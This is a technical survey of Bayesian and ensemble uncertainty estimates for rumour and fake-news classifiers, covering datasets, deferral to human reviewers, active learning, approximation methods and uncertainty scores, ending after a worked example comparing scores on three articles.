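# Uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks in misinformation classifiers: human review, active learning and domain shift

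## What misinformation classifiers do and why some cases go to people

A misinformation classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a post, article or claim to a class such as true, false or unverified. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and for each new example it produces a probability for every class. Some classifiers also estimate how uncertain their predictions are, usually with an approximate Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of the network's weights, or a deep ensemble, which compares several networks trained from different random starting points. These estimates can identify doubtful cases for a human reviewer and the unlabelled posts that would improve the model most if somebody labelled them. Both uses depend on the estimated uncertainty being high where the model is likely to be wrong, including on topics and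 platforms that its training data did not cover.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest classifiers use only the wording of a post or article, while others also use the replies. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes four stances a reply can take, which are support, denial, query and plain comment. It illustrates them with a thread from the 2014 Sydney siege, in which a tweet reported that gunmen were holding hostages in a café and that ISIS flags were on display. One user replied that they were not ISIS flags, and another asked how the poster knew. A model can use the mix of stances as evidence. *Journalist-in-the-Loop* (Karmakharm, Aletras and Bontcheva, 2019) presents a newsroom tool whose model takes in the original tweet, a list of words that occur often in false rumours, and the proportions of replies that support, deny or do neither.

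Classifiers also commonly use information about the source, such as the age of the account, the publisher's web address or how its site is hosted. In *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection, Xiao and Mayer (2023) call such signals proxies because they tend to accompany falsehood but do not establish whether a given statement is false. About 60% of the papers on single claims relied on proxies such as writing style, the reputation of the source or user comments.

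*The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal et al., 2025) describes four stages of automated fact-checking: choosing claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true, and producing a justification. A classifier that skips retrieval can judge a post only by how it looks and how people react to it. That is a weak basis for a verdict, and probably the main reason some of its cases should go to people.

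The model most directly relevant to uncertainty in this field is of that second, evidence-free type. Kochkina and Liakata (2020), in *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, split a tree-shaped Twitter conversation into branches, each running from the original tweet to a final reply. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, produces class probabilities for each branch, and the average over all branches is the prediction for the conversation. As replies arrived one by one, the predicted class changed in only 5 to 20% of conversations, so the predictions seem to have depended mostly on the original tweet.

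### Detection, verification and fake news

Derczynski and colleagues use "rumour" to mean a "circulating story of questionable veracity" that seems credible but is hard to verify. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) divides the handling of a rumour into four steps: detecting it, collecting the posts about it, classifying their stance, and verifying it.

Rumour detection separates unverified stories from everything else, without judging whether they are true. Rumour verification then labels each rumour true, false or unverified. In the data that Kochkina and colleagues released, only 27% of the rumours proved false and 44% proved true, so anyone who treated every detected rumour as misinformation would be wrong most of the time.

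Fake news classifiers usually label whole articles as either fake or real. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) defines fake news as false information spread deliberately to deceive, but the text alone can seldom show that intent.

The class "unverified" means that the public evidence has not yet shown a story to be true or false. This is easy to confuse with uncertainty in the model, but a model can be almost certain that a rumour belongs in this class. The RumourEval competitions, which Derczynski and colleagues launched in 2017, mixed the two by asking systems for a confidence between 0 and 1 and requiring a 0 for any rumour that could not be verified. In *RumourEval 2019*, the proposal for the second competition, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) justify scoring the confidence values partly by saying that a newsroom or platform might use them to triage rumours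 for manual checking.

### Where the labels come from

Journalists produced the most careful labels. For *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (2015), a team from the Swiss news service Swissinfo read 1,185 Twitter threads and marked 291 as rumours, so about three-quarters of the threads gave them nothing to verify. For RumourEval, journalists then looked for official statements or other trustworthy evidence that settled each story. Journalists are hard to replace in this work. For *All-in-one*, a researcher without journalistic training labelled the rumours from the five largest news events and agreed with the journalists on only 60 to 65% of them. Stance labelling is much easier to outsource. For *RumourEval 2019*, Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers three US cents per tweet to label stance, but took the truth labels from Snopes and similar sites.

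Fact-checking sites are the second main source, but their rating scales differ (PolitiFact has six grades, while GossipCop scored stories from 0 for fake to 10 for real) and they mostly cover stories that look false. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored below 5. To get real entertainment news as well, Shu and colleagues counted every article from E! Online as real.

That last step already assigns a source-level label, since the publisher determines the class and nobody checks the article. The ISOT corpus, also distributed as the "Fake and Real News" dataset, labels every article this way. Its real articles all come from Reuters. Its fake ones come from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable, mostly in 2016 and 2017, according to *Dac-Fake* (2025), a detection paper that trains on the corpus. Source-level labels take little work to produce, but they make it easy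 for classifiers to learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with truth. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found the news agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier that saw only the subject field separated the classes perfectly, because the two groups share no subject headings.

Xiao and Mayer tested what such a classifier detects. They reproduced a published model that scored 99.5% on ISOT, then collected 100 genuine articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. They falsified half of each set by negating verbs and changing names and figures, which left the house style intact. Accuracy on the two altered sets was 50.7% and 49.2%, about the same as random guessing.

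Old datasets are another problem. About half of the papers on single claims used PolitiFact or LIAR, a set of political statements from PolitiFact released in 2017. Of the papers on full articles, 44% used public datasets that were already years old when the research began. A breaking story has no labels until somebody has done the reporting, but labels would be most useful before then.

### The datasets

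Six collections supply nearly all the misinformation results in the sections that follow.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Who labelled | Counts from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHEME | 2,402 rumour threads (and 4,023 non-rumours) from Twitter on nine news events | true, false, unverified | journalists | Kochkina and colleagues |
| Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 | 1,374 and 735 Twitter conversations | true, false, unverified, non-rumour | taken from debunking sites such as Snopes | Kochkina and Liakata |
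| RumourEval | 325 Twitter threads in 2017; 446 threads from Twitter and Reddit in 2019 | true, false, unverified | journalists in 2017; Snopes and similar sites for the 2019 additions | Gorrell and colleagues |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact part | 432 fake and 624 real political articles | fake, real | PolitiFact | Shu and colleagues |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop part | 5,323 fake and 16,817 real entertainment articles | fake, real | GossipCop for fake, E! Online as publisher for real | Shu and colleagues |
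| ISOT | 23,481 fake and 21,417 real articles | fake, real | the publisher's reputation | Verma |

PHEME's nine events are very unlike one another. In the threads on the Ferguson unrest 266 of 284 rumours stayed unverified, while 222 of the 229 about a supposed Prince concert in Toronto were false. Researchers normally train on eight events and test on the ninth, which is a hard test and a realistic one. RumourEval's 2017 threads come largely from PHEME, so a result on one is not independent support for a result on the other. (Kochkina and Liakata count 2,410 rumours in PHEME, a difference too small to matter.)

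Small test sets are a bigger worry. RumourEval 2017 tested truth predictions on 28 rumours. Of the five teams that worked without outside material, the best two each scored 0.536, or 15 correct. Karmakharm and colleagues report that always guessing the most common class would have scored 0.429, which matches the published label counts (8 true, 12 false, 8 unverified). Derczynski and colleagues put the same baseline at 0.571, which no team beat. Two years later, the model built by Karmakharm and colleagues scored 0.607, or 17 correct, two more than the 2017 winners.

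### Softmax confidence

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns a raw score for each class into a probability. If the raw scores are $v_1, \dots, v_C$ for $C$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{v_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities in a single run of the network. Suppose a model gives a rumour raw scores of 4 for true, 1 for false and 0 for unverified. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model classifies the rumour as true with a confidence of 0.94.

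That calculation uses no evidence about the rumour. It depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so scores of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same 0.94. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, they cannot show that the post is unlike anything in the training data.

Kochkina and Liakata's experiment on PHEME shows how far softmax confidence can be from accuracy. With one event set aside for tuning, their network classified 27.8% of the conversations correctly, which is worse than picking one of the three classes at random. Its softmax confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.646. This measure groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap in each group between confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps by group size, so zero is perfect. Because so few answers were correct, underconfident predictions can account for at most 0.278 of the error, and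 more than half of it must come from overconfident ones. Softmax confidence was still slightly informative. When Kochkina and Liakata discarded the 1,057 conversations with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to 33.2%.

The same kind of network had lower errors on Twitter 15 (0.265) and Twitter 16 (0.191). Those datasets have balanced classes and do not hold out a whole news event for testing. Some of the error on PHEME is therefore probably due to domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The effect can be severe, as in Verma's audit, where models that scored above 0.98 on ISOT ranked the claims in LIAR barely better than chance.

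A badly scaled score may still rank cases usefully, with the most likely errors at one end, and some uses need only the ranking. Experiments are needed to determine whether the Bayesian and ensemble estimates rank cases better than plain softmax confidence.

### The people at the other end

Deferral means handing a case to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's prediction. Active learning means letting the model choose which unlabelled examples people label next. Both use the same limited hours of skilled work.

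Xiao and Mayer, whose review now extends to early 2025, conclude that trust and safety work on platforms remains heavily manual, with users reporting posts and human moderators handling the reports. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme and move to something like Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on misleading posts. Nandi and colleagues also describe platforms as relying more on such community tools.

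The change matters for deferral because someone has to review the deferred cases. A platform can put a doubtful post in a moderator's queue and expect an answer, but volunteers choose what to write about, so the platform can at most show them doubtful posts first.

Whoever does the reviewing can check only a small fraction of the posts. Xiao and Mayer put the volume on popular platforms at hundreds of thousands of posts per minute. Even at 100,000 a minute, with only one post in a hundred making a claim worth checking, a classifier that handled 99% of those claims would send people ten cases a minute, or 14,400 a day. Some of those cases would take a journalist hours.

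Labelling for active learning has to fit into the time reviewers have left. Karmakharm and colleagues designed their newsroom tool to request no more than ten to fifteen labels per rumour because journalists' time is valuable. They had some evidence that this would be enough, since in earlier work by members of the same group, as few as ten labelled examples from a newly emerging rumour improved accuracy by at least 10%.

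## How a neural network is made approximately Bayesian

Ordinary training gives each weight in the network a single value, and softmax confidence comes from that one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training posts about as well but disagree about a new post. A Bayesian neural network averages over the plausible settings, so its predictions reflect that disagreement. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so every working system approximates it. Researchers developed the main approximations on images and small numerical datasets, so the results below come from such data unless the text says otherwise.

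### The exact calculation

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the labelled training examples. The calculation starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before anybody looks at the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the plausibility of each setting given the data:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

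Here $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the training labels. The class probabilities for a new post $x$ are then an average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* prove that no prediction has a lower expected error than the Bayesian one if the true model is among the possible settings of the weights and the prior is reasonable. Both conditions are doubtful for a misinformation classifier, since no setting of the weights can judge truth from wording alone.

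Exact Bayesian inference is impractical for a neural network because it requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights. *To BAN or Not to BAN* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020) trained small hate speech classifiers with at most 3 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 3 million weights would have more than 10^900,000 possible settings. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that the integrals can't be solved exactly with a formula either, because of the way a network's output depends on its weights.

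Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights step by step, can sample from the posterior by brute force. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the largest such experiment, some chains of samples needed more than 60 million passes through a set of small photographs to settle. Other researchers have since questioned whether even those chains covered the whole posterior.

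The practical answer is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, draw $S$ settings from it, and average their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(y \mid x, \theta^{(s)}\big), \qquad \theta^{(s)} \sim q(\theta)$$

Suppose four settings give a rumour probabilities of 0.94, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.25 of being true. The average is 0.61, and the wide spread is a warning that a single network, reporting only its own 0.94, could not have given. (Turning the spread into a score, usually with entropy or mutual information, is a separate step.)

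This estimate can be wrong because $S$ is small or because $q$ is a poor approximation to the posterior. Drawing more samples reduces the first error but not the second. If the probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 10 runs has a standard error of about 0.06, and the average of 100 runs about 0.02.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They ran the trained network $T$ times on the same input, with different units set to zero each time, and averaged the outputs.

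Each run uses a thinned copy of the learned weights. If $M_i$ is the learned weight matrix of layer $i$ and $p_i$ the probability of keeping a unit, the run uses

$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 if the unit stays and 0 if it goes. The distribution $q$ is the collection of all these thinned networks. To connect it with Bayes' rule, Gal and Ghahramani took a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions, and asked which matrices $M_i$ bring $q$ closest to its posterior. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. After some approximation, the quantity to minimise turned out to be the ordinary dropout training loss plus weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. On this reading, anybody who had trained a network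 with dropout had already fitted $q$ without meaning to.

One demonstration tested a digit classifier on twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. The classifier labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the rest 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax values from 100 runs could cover the whole range from 0 to 1, although any single run could give a very confident prediction.

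The method needs no extra training or storage, but predicting the label of each post takes $T$ runs of the network instead of one. The runs can be done in parallel on the same hardware, so prediction need not take longer. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

Someone has to choose the dropout rate, and the choice can change the uncertainty estimates. In Gal and Ghahramani's test on atmospheric carbon dioxide records, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that a rate of 0.5 was worse than 0.1 on handwritten digits. Miok and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a pre-trained language model, to flag unreliable hate speech predictions in English, Croatian and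 Slovene. They kept the rate of 0.1 used in BERT's pre-training because they estimated that repeating the pre-training would take more than a month on four specialised processors. They listed this as a limitation, noting that other rates might suit reliability estimates better.

The activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, also affects the uncertainty estimate, though people usually choose it without considering uncertainty. In the carbon dioxide test, the network's uncertainty kept rising far from the data with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

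Dropout also has the clearest record on misinformation of any of the approximations. Kochkina and Liakata's rumour verification model uses it, mainly because a network already trained with dropout can estimate uncertainty without further training.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble uses separate networks instead of thinned copies. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train $M$ networks of the same design on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. For classification, the prediction is the unweighted average of the $M$ sets of class probabilities. The training loss must be a proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. The cross-entropy loss used by most classifiers is one.

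An older kind of ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made neural networks worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights were enough to make the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on slightly perturbed inputs, but they describe that step as optional, and its benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

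Ensembles have five members by default because adding more brings little further improvement. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, one network misclassified 22.2% of the images, two misclassified 20.5%, five 19.1% and ten 18.7%, so five networks gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did. In the same paper's tests on digits and house numbers, ensembles also beat MC dropout with an equal number of runs.

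*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes ensembles as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty, but notes that an ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training and $M$ complete sets of weights. Prediction takes about as much computation as with any method that needs $M$ runs. These requirements matter for a model with billions of weights, but not much for a rumour classifier with a few million.

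An ensemble's result depends on how much its members differ as well as how many there are. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) warns that different random starts can reach the same solution, in which case the extra members add little. Classifiers built on a pre-trained language model seem especially prone to this. If every member starts from the same pre-trained weights, only the new output layer and the order of the examples are random, and the members may agree because of the weights they share.

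### Variational inference

Blundell and colleagues took the idea of a distribution over weights more literally, in a method they call Bayes by Backprop. Each weight gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in place of a single value, and training adjusts both. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big]$$

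The KL term grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, and the expected log-likelihood grows as the sampled networks fit the labels better. Because $p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, minimising $\mathcal{F}$ is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, and it avoids computing $p(\mathcal{D})$, which is an intractable integral.

A training step goes as follows. The program draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight and sets the weight to

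$$w = \mu + \log(1 + e^{\rho})\,\epsilon$$

where $\rho$ is an unrestricted number that fixes $\sigma$ and the logarithm keeps $\sigma$ positive. It then computes the usual gradients for this sampled network and uses them to update $\mu$ and $\rho$. A weight with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = -3$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its value hardly moves between samples. With $\rho = 1$ the standard deviation would be 1.3, and the data would have said very little about that weight. At prediction time the program draws a fresh set of weights for each run and averages the outputs.

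Variational inference doubles the number of parameters. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) report in *Laplace Redux* that variational networks and ensembles took two to five times as long as a single network, and they describe variational training as slower and often unstable. Their variational network also lost some accuracy on image data, which matters if the same model has to make the final decisions.

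The prior is the setting that needs the most care. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one narrow, and chose the widths by cross-validation. When they let training adjust the widths, results got worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor starting weights and then held the network near them. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026) gives default widths of 0.1 and 1.5.

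The shape of $q$ also limits the approximation. Giving each weight an independent normal distribution ignores how weights compensate for each other. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) note in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that such approximations are known to underestimate uncertainty.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. Training with weight decay finds a peak of the posterior under a normally distributed prior. The approximation centers a normal distribution on that peak and matches its width to the curvature there, so the distribution is narrower for weights where small changes raise the loss more quickly.

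The curvature matrix has one row and one column for each weight, which makes it hopeless for a whole network. BERT's standard version has roughly 110 million weights, so the matrix would have about $10^{16}$ entries. The last-layer version therefore freezes everything except the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. With BERT's 768 features and three classes, that layer has 2,307 parameters and the matrix about 5 million entries. In symbols,

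$$q(\theta_L) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat{\theta}_L,\, H_L^{-1}\big)$$

where $\hat{\theta}_L$ holds the trained weights of the last layer and $H_L$ the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to them.

Prediction does not require repeated runs. One run produces the features, and the uncertainty in the last layer gives each raw class score a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. For two classes, a standard formula called the probit approximation then gives the averaged probability as

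$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if its variance is zero and 0.79 if its variance is 10. The variance is larger for combinations of features that were rare in the training data.

Daxberger and colleagues found that their version took negligible extra time and memory and kept the original network's accuracy. The variance of the prior has to be tuned, either on held-out data or by a calculation on the training data, and keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix did significantly worse than keeping more of its structure. They also tried the method on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, in classifiers of toxic comments and product reviews. It was much better calibrated than the plain network and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling, which rescales the scores with a single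 number and involves no distribution over weights.

Earlier work had shown that an ordinary ReLU network can become arbitrarily confident far from its training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that an approximate normal distribution over the weights corrects this, and that applying it only to the last layer, which takes less compute, is enough. But the result concerns distance in the inputs, and the earlier, frozen layers can map a hoax on a new topic to features similar to those of the training data.

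| Method | What is new in training | Prediction for one post | Cost compared with one network | Main settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC dropout | nothing, if the network already uses dropout | $T$ runs with dropout on | same training and storage, $T$ times the prediction | dropout rate, $T$, activation function |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ separate networks | one run of each network | $M$ times everything | $M$, how much the members differ |
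| Variational inference | a mean and a spread for each weight | $S$ runs with newly drawn weights | twice the parameters, slower training | prior, shape of $q$, $S$ |
| Last-layer Laplace | a normal distribution fitted after training | one run and a short formula | almost the same | prior variance, structure of the covariance |

### Do dropout and ensembles count as Bayesian?

Few people dispute that variational inference and the Laplace approximation are Bayesian methods, if rough ones, but people disagree more about whether MC dropout and deep ensembles are Bayesian.

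In an early objection to dropout, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas practitioners often fix the dropout rate without reference to it. Suppose a model has a single weight, whose best value is 2, and the dropout rate is 10%. The weight is then 2 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other, so its standard deviation is 0.6. A true posterior would narrow as examples accumulated, but the dropout version's standard deviation would stay at 0.6 however many there were. Larger networks can partly avoid this problem by learning weights for which dropping units hardly changes the output on familiar inputs.

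Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a fault in the derivation. Their criticism carries some weight because Ghahramani was an author of the original paper. Dropout puts all its probability on a set of weight settings so thin that the true posterior gives it probability zero, much as a normal distribution over a plane gives zero probability to any single line. The KL divergence that the derivation claims to minimise is therefore undefined. Hron and colleagues proposed a modified divergence, which earlier fixes for the problem approach in the limit. They were less hopeful about a variant that multiplies units by normally distributed noise, because its assumed prior generally leads to a posterior whose total probability is infinite. An earlier version of the work, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), had already shown this.

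Le Folgoc and colleagues went further and called dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which dropout could produce only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions. None of these was the true model, so dropout gave the true model probability zero. Dropout's approximate posterior also always has several peaks, even when the true posterior has one, and their positions depend on which weights are set to zero. They suggest treating dropout as a change to the prior, combined with an ordinary single estimate of the weights.

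I would not rely on the zero-probability objection for a classifier, because it applies equally to any method that keeps a finite number of networks, and only the predictions matter. The objection about data is more serious, because active learning depends on the disagreement between runs shrinking as people supply labels, and a fixed dropout rate does not guarantee this.

 The dispute over ensembles runs the other way, because their inventors were the ones who called them non-Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reasoned that Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble combines several models to get something better than any of them. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, replied that a deep ensemble does average in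 the Bayesian way. Its members sit on different peaks of the posterior, and as data accumulate and the posterior narrows, the ensemble collapses along with it. They added that covering several peaks can approximate the integral better than describing one peak in detail. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out the assumption this requires, which is that equal spikes of probability at the peaks can stand in for the whole posterior:

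$$q(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta\big(\theta - \hat{\theta}_m\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a spike at the trained weights $\hat{\theta}_m$ of member $m$. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* points out that every member gets the same weight, even though some peaks may be far more probable than others. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, so ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) tries to reconcile ensembles with Bayesian inference through empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior from the data. However, Blundell and colleagues had already remarked that the validity of empirical Bayes is much debated.

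Jordahn and colleagues tested whether a more faithful approximation works better. They trained each network 30 times, built ensembles of up to 20 members, and compared plain ensembles with ensembles whose members each had a local distribution around their weights. The data were photographs, molecules and SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled by sentiment. The local distributions clearly helped a single network. At ten members, the plain ensembles had the best average rank for the quality of their probabilities, 2.2 out of 5, against 3.5 for ensembles with last-layer Laplace. The more Bayesian versions did slightly better on data from a different source, but often did worse on familiar data. How faithful a method is in theory is therefore a poor guide to which one to use, and a team building a misinformation classifier would learn more from comparing the methods on its own posts.

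### Large language models

Newer misinformation classifiers may be large language models with billions of weights, and five copies of such a model are seldom affordable. Low-rank adapters offer a way round this. The developer freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A Bayesian adapter keeps $W$ fixed and puts the distribution over $A$ and $B$ only, much as last-layer Laplace restricts it to one layer. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer.

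Yang and colleagues (2023) fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter after fine-tuning, while the BLoB method of Wang and colleagues (2024) learns means and variances during fine-tuning, as Bayes by Backprop does. Samplawski and colleagues (2025) reduced the added parameters to about a thousand by defining the distribution over a much smaller space and using the adapter's own matrices to project samples back to the full set of weights. This let them apply their method to a model with four times as many weights as earlier work had handled. These experiments used reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, not misinformation data.

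Bayesian adapters reduce training and storage requirements, but sampling still requires running the whole language model several times for each post. They also leave out a good deal of uncertainty because the distribution covers only what fine-tuning changed. Everything the model learned in pre-training stays fixed, including any false or outdated facts.

### A distribution over the claim

*Reply-Aided Detection of Misinformation via Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang et al., 2019) describes a model with fixed weights and a probability distribution over a latent variable, a hidden vector that represents the claim. The model computes this distribution from the claim's text, then updates it using the output of an LSTM that processes the replies in the order they arrived. The classifier uses samples of the vector to label the claim true or false, and the spread of its outputs serves as the uncertainty.

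This spread measures something different from the others. Blundell and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in a network's hidden units, which is about a particular observation, from uncertainty in its weights, which is about which network is appropriate. Replies that contradict each other could reasonably widen the distribution for a claim, but a lack of training examples on its topic would not necessarily widen it, because the weights that produce the distribution are a single estimate.

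On RumourEval, the model classified 17 of the 21 test claims correctly (80.95%) and the best baseline classified 16 (76.19%), a difference that could easily be luck. The paper never tests the uncertainty values, for instance by checking whether the model misclassified the claims with the widest spread. It therefore gives no evidence that this spread would pick out cases for human review any better than softmax confidence.

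## Turning repeated predictions into an uncertainty score

MC dropout, deep ensembles and variational inference all produce several sets of class probabilities for the same post, one from each run. Sorting posts in a review queue or labelling tool requires a single score, so somebody has to choose a formula to combine the runs. The common formulas can rank the same posts quite differently.

### Scores that use only the average

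Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability that run $t$ gives to class $k$, with $T$ runs and $C$ classes, and let $\bar{p}_k$ be its average over the runs. Predictive entropy measures how evenly this average spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} \bar{p}_k \log_2 \bar{p}_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and 1.58 bits for three.

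Simpler scores include least confidence, which is 1 minus the largest probability, and the margin, which is the gap between the two largest. A small margin means high uncertainty. Kochkina and Liakata also mention the ratio of the top two, and report similar conclusions on rumours when they swapped one of these scores for another.

With only two classes, such as fake and real, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank articles in the same order of uncertainty. Let $m$ be the larger of the two averaged probabilities. Least confidence is $1 - m$, the margin is $2m - 1$, and entropy falls steadily as $m$ rises from 0.5 to 1. An article with $m = 0.7$ has a least confidence of 0.3, a margin of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. At $m = 0.8$ the values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.72 bits. The article with $m = 0.7$ is therefore more uncertain by all three scores, as is the article with the smaller $m$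 in any other pair.

With three classes, margin, least confidence and entropy can rank rumours differently. For example, if one rumour has averaged probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the first is more uncertain by margin, but the second is more uncertain by least confidence and entropy.

### Scores that use the disagreement between runs

A fake-or-real classifier therefore gains new information only from scores that look at the separate runs. The crudest is the variation ratio. Each run votes for its most probable class, and the score is the share of runs that voted against the winner:

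$$\mathrm{VR} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{mode}}}{T}$$

where $T_{\text{mode}}$ is the number of votes for the most popular class. Variance uses the probabilities themselves. Kochkina and Liakata compute it for each class and keep the largest value:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \max_k \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(p_{t,k} - \bar{p}_k\right)^2$$

Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single runs, and mutual information is what remains of the predictive entropy after subtracting it:

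$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the runs' predictions from their mean, so it is zero only when all the runs agree exactly. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* follows the usual interpretation, in which expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data) and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty (which more training examples would reduce). In its example, expected entropy is high where two classes overlap, and mutual information is high where there are no training data.

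In this example, a classifier runs five times on each of three articles to show how the scores behave. Each run gives a probability that the article is fake. Entropies are in bits, and a probability of exactly 0.5 counts as a vote for fake.

| Article | Five runs | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Variation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
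| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score based on the average is the same for A and B. But all five runs give A roughly even odds, as they might for a one-line report of a resignation whose wording gives no clue to whether it is true, while the predictions for B differ widely from run to run. Mutual information is higher for B than for A, but it is the same for A and C, so a queue sorted by it would leave A at the bottom despite its uncertainty.

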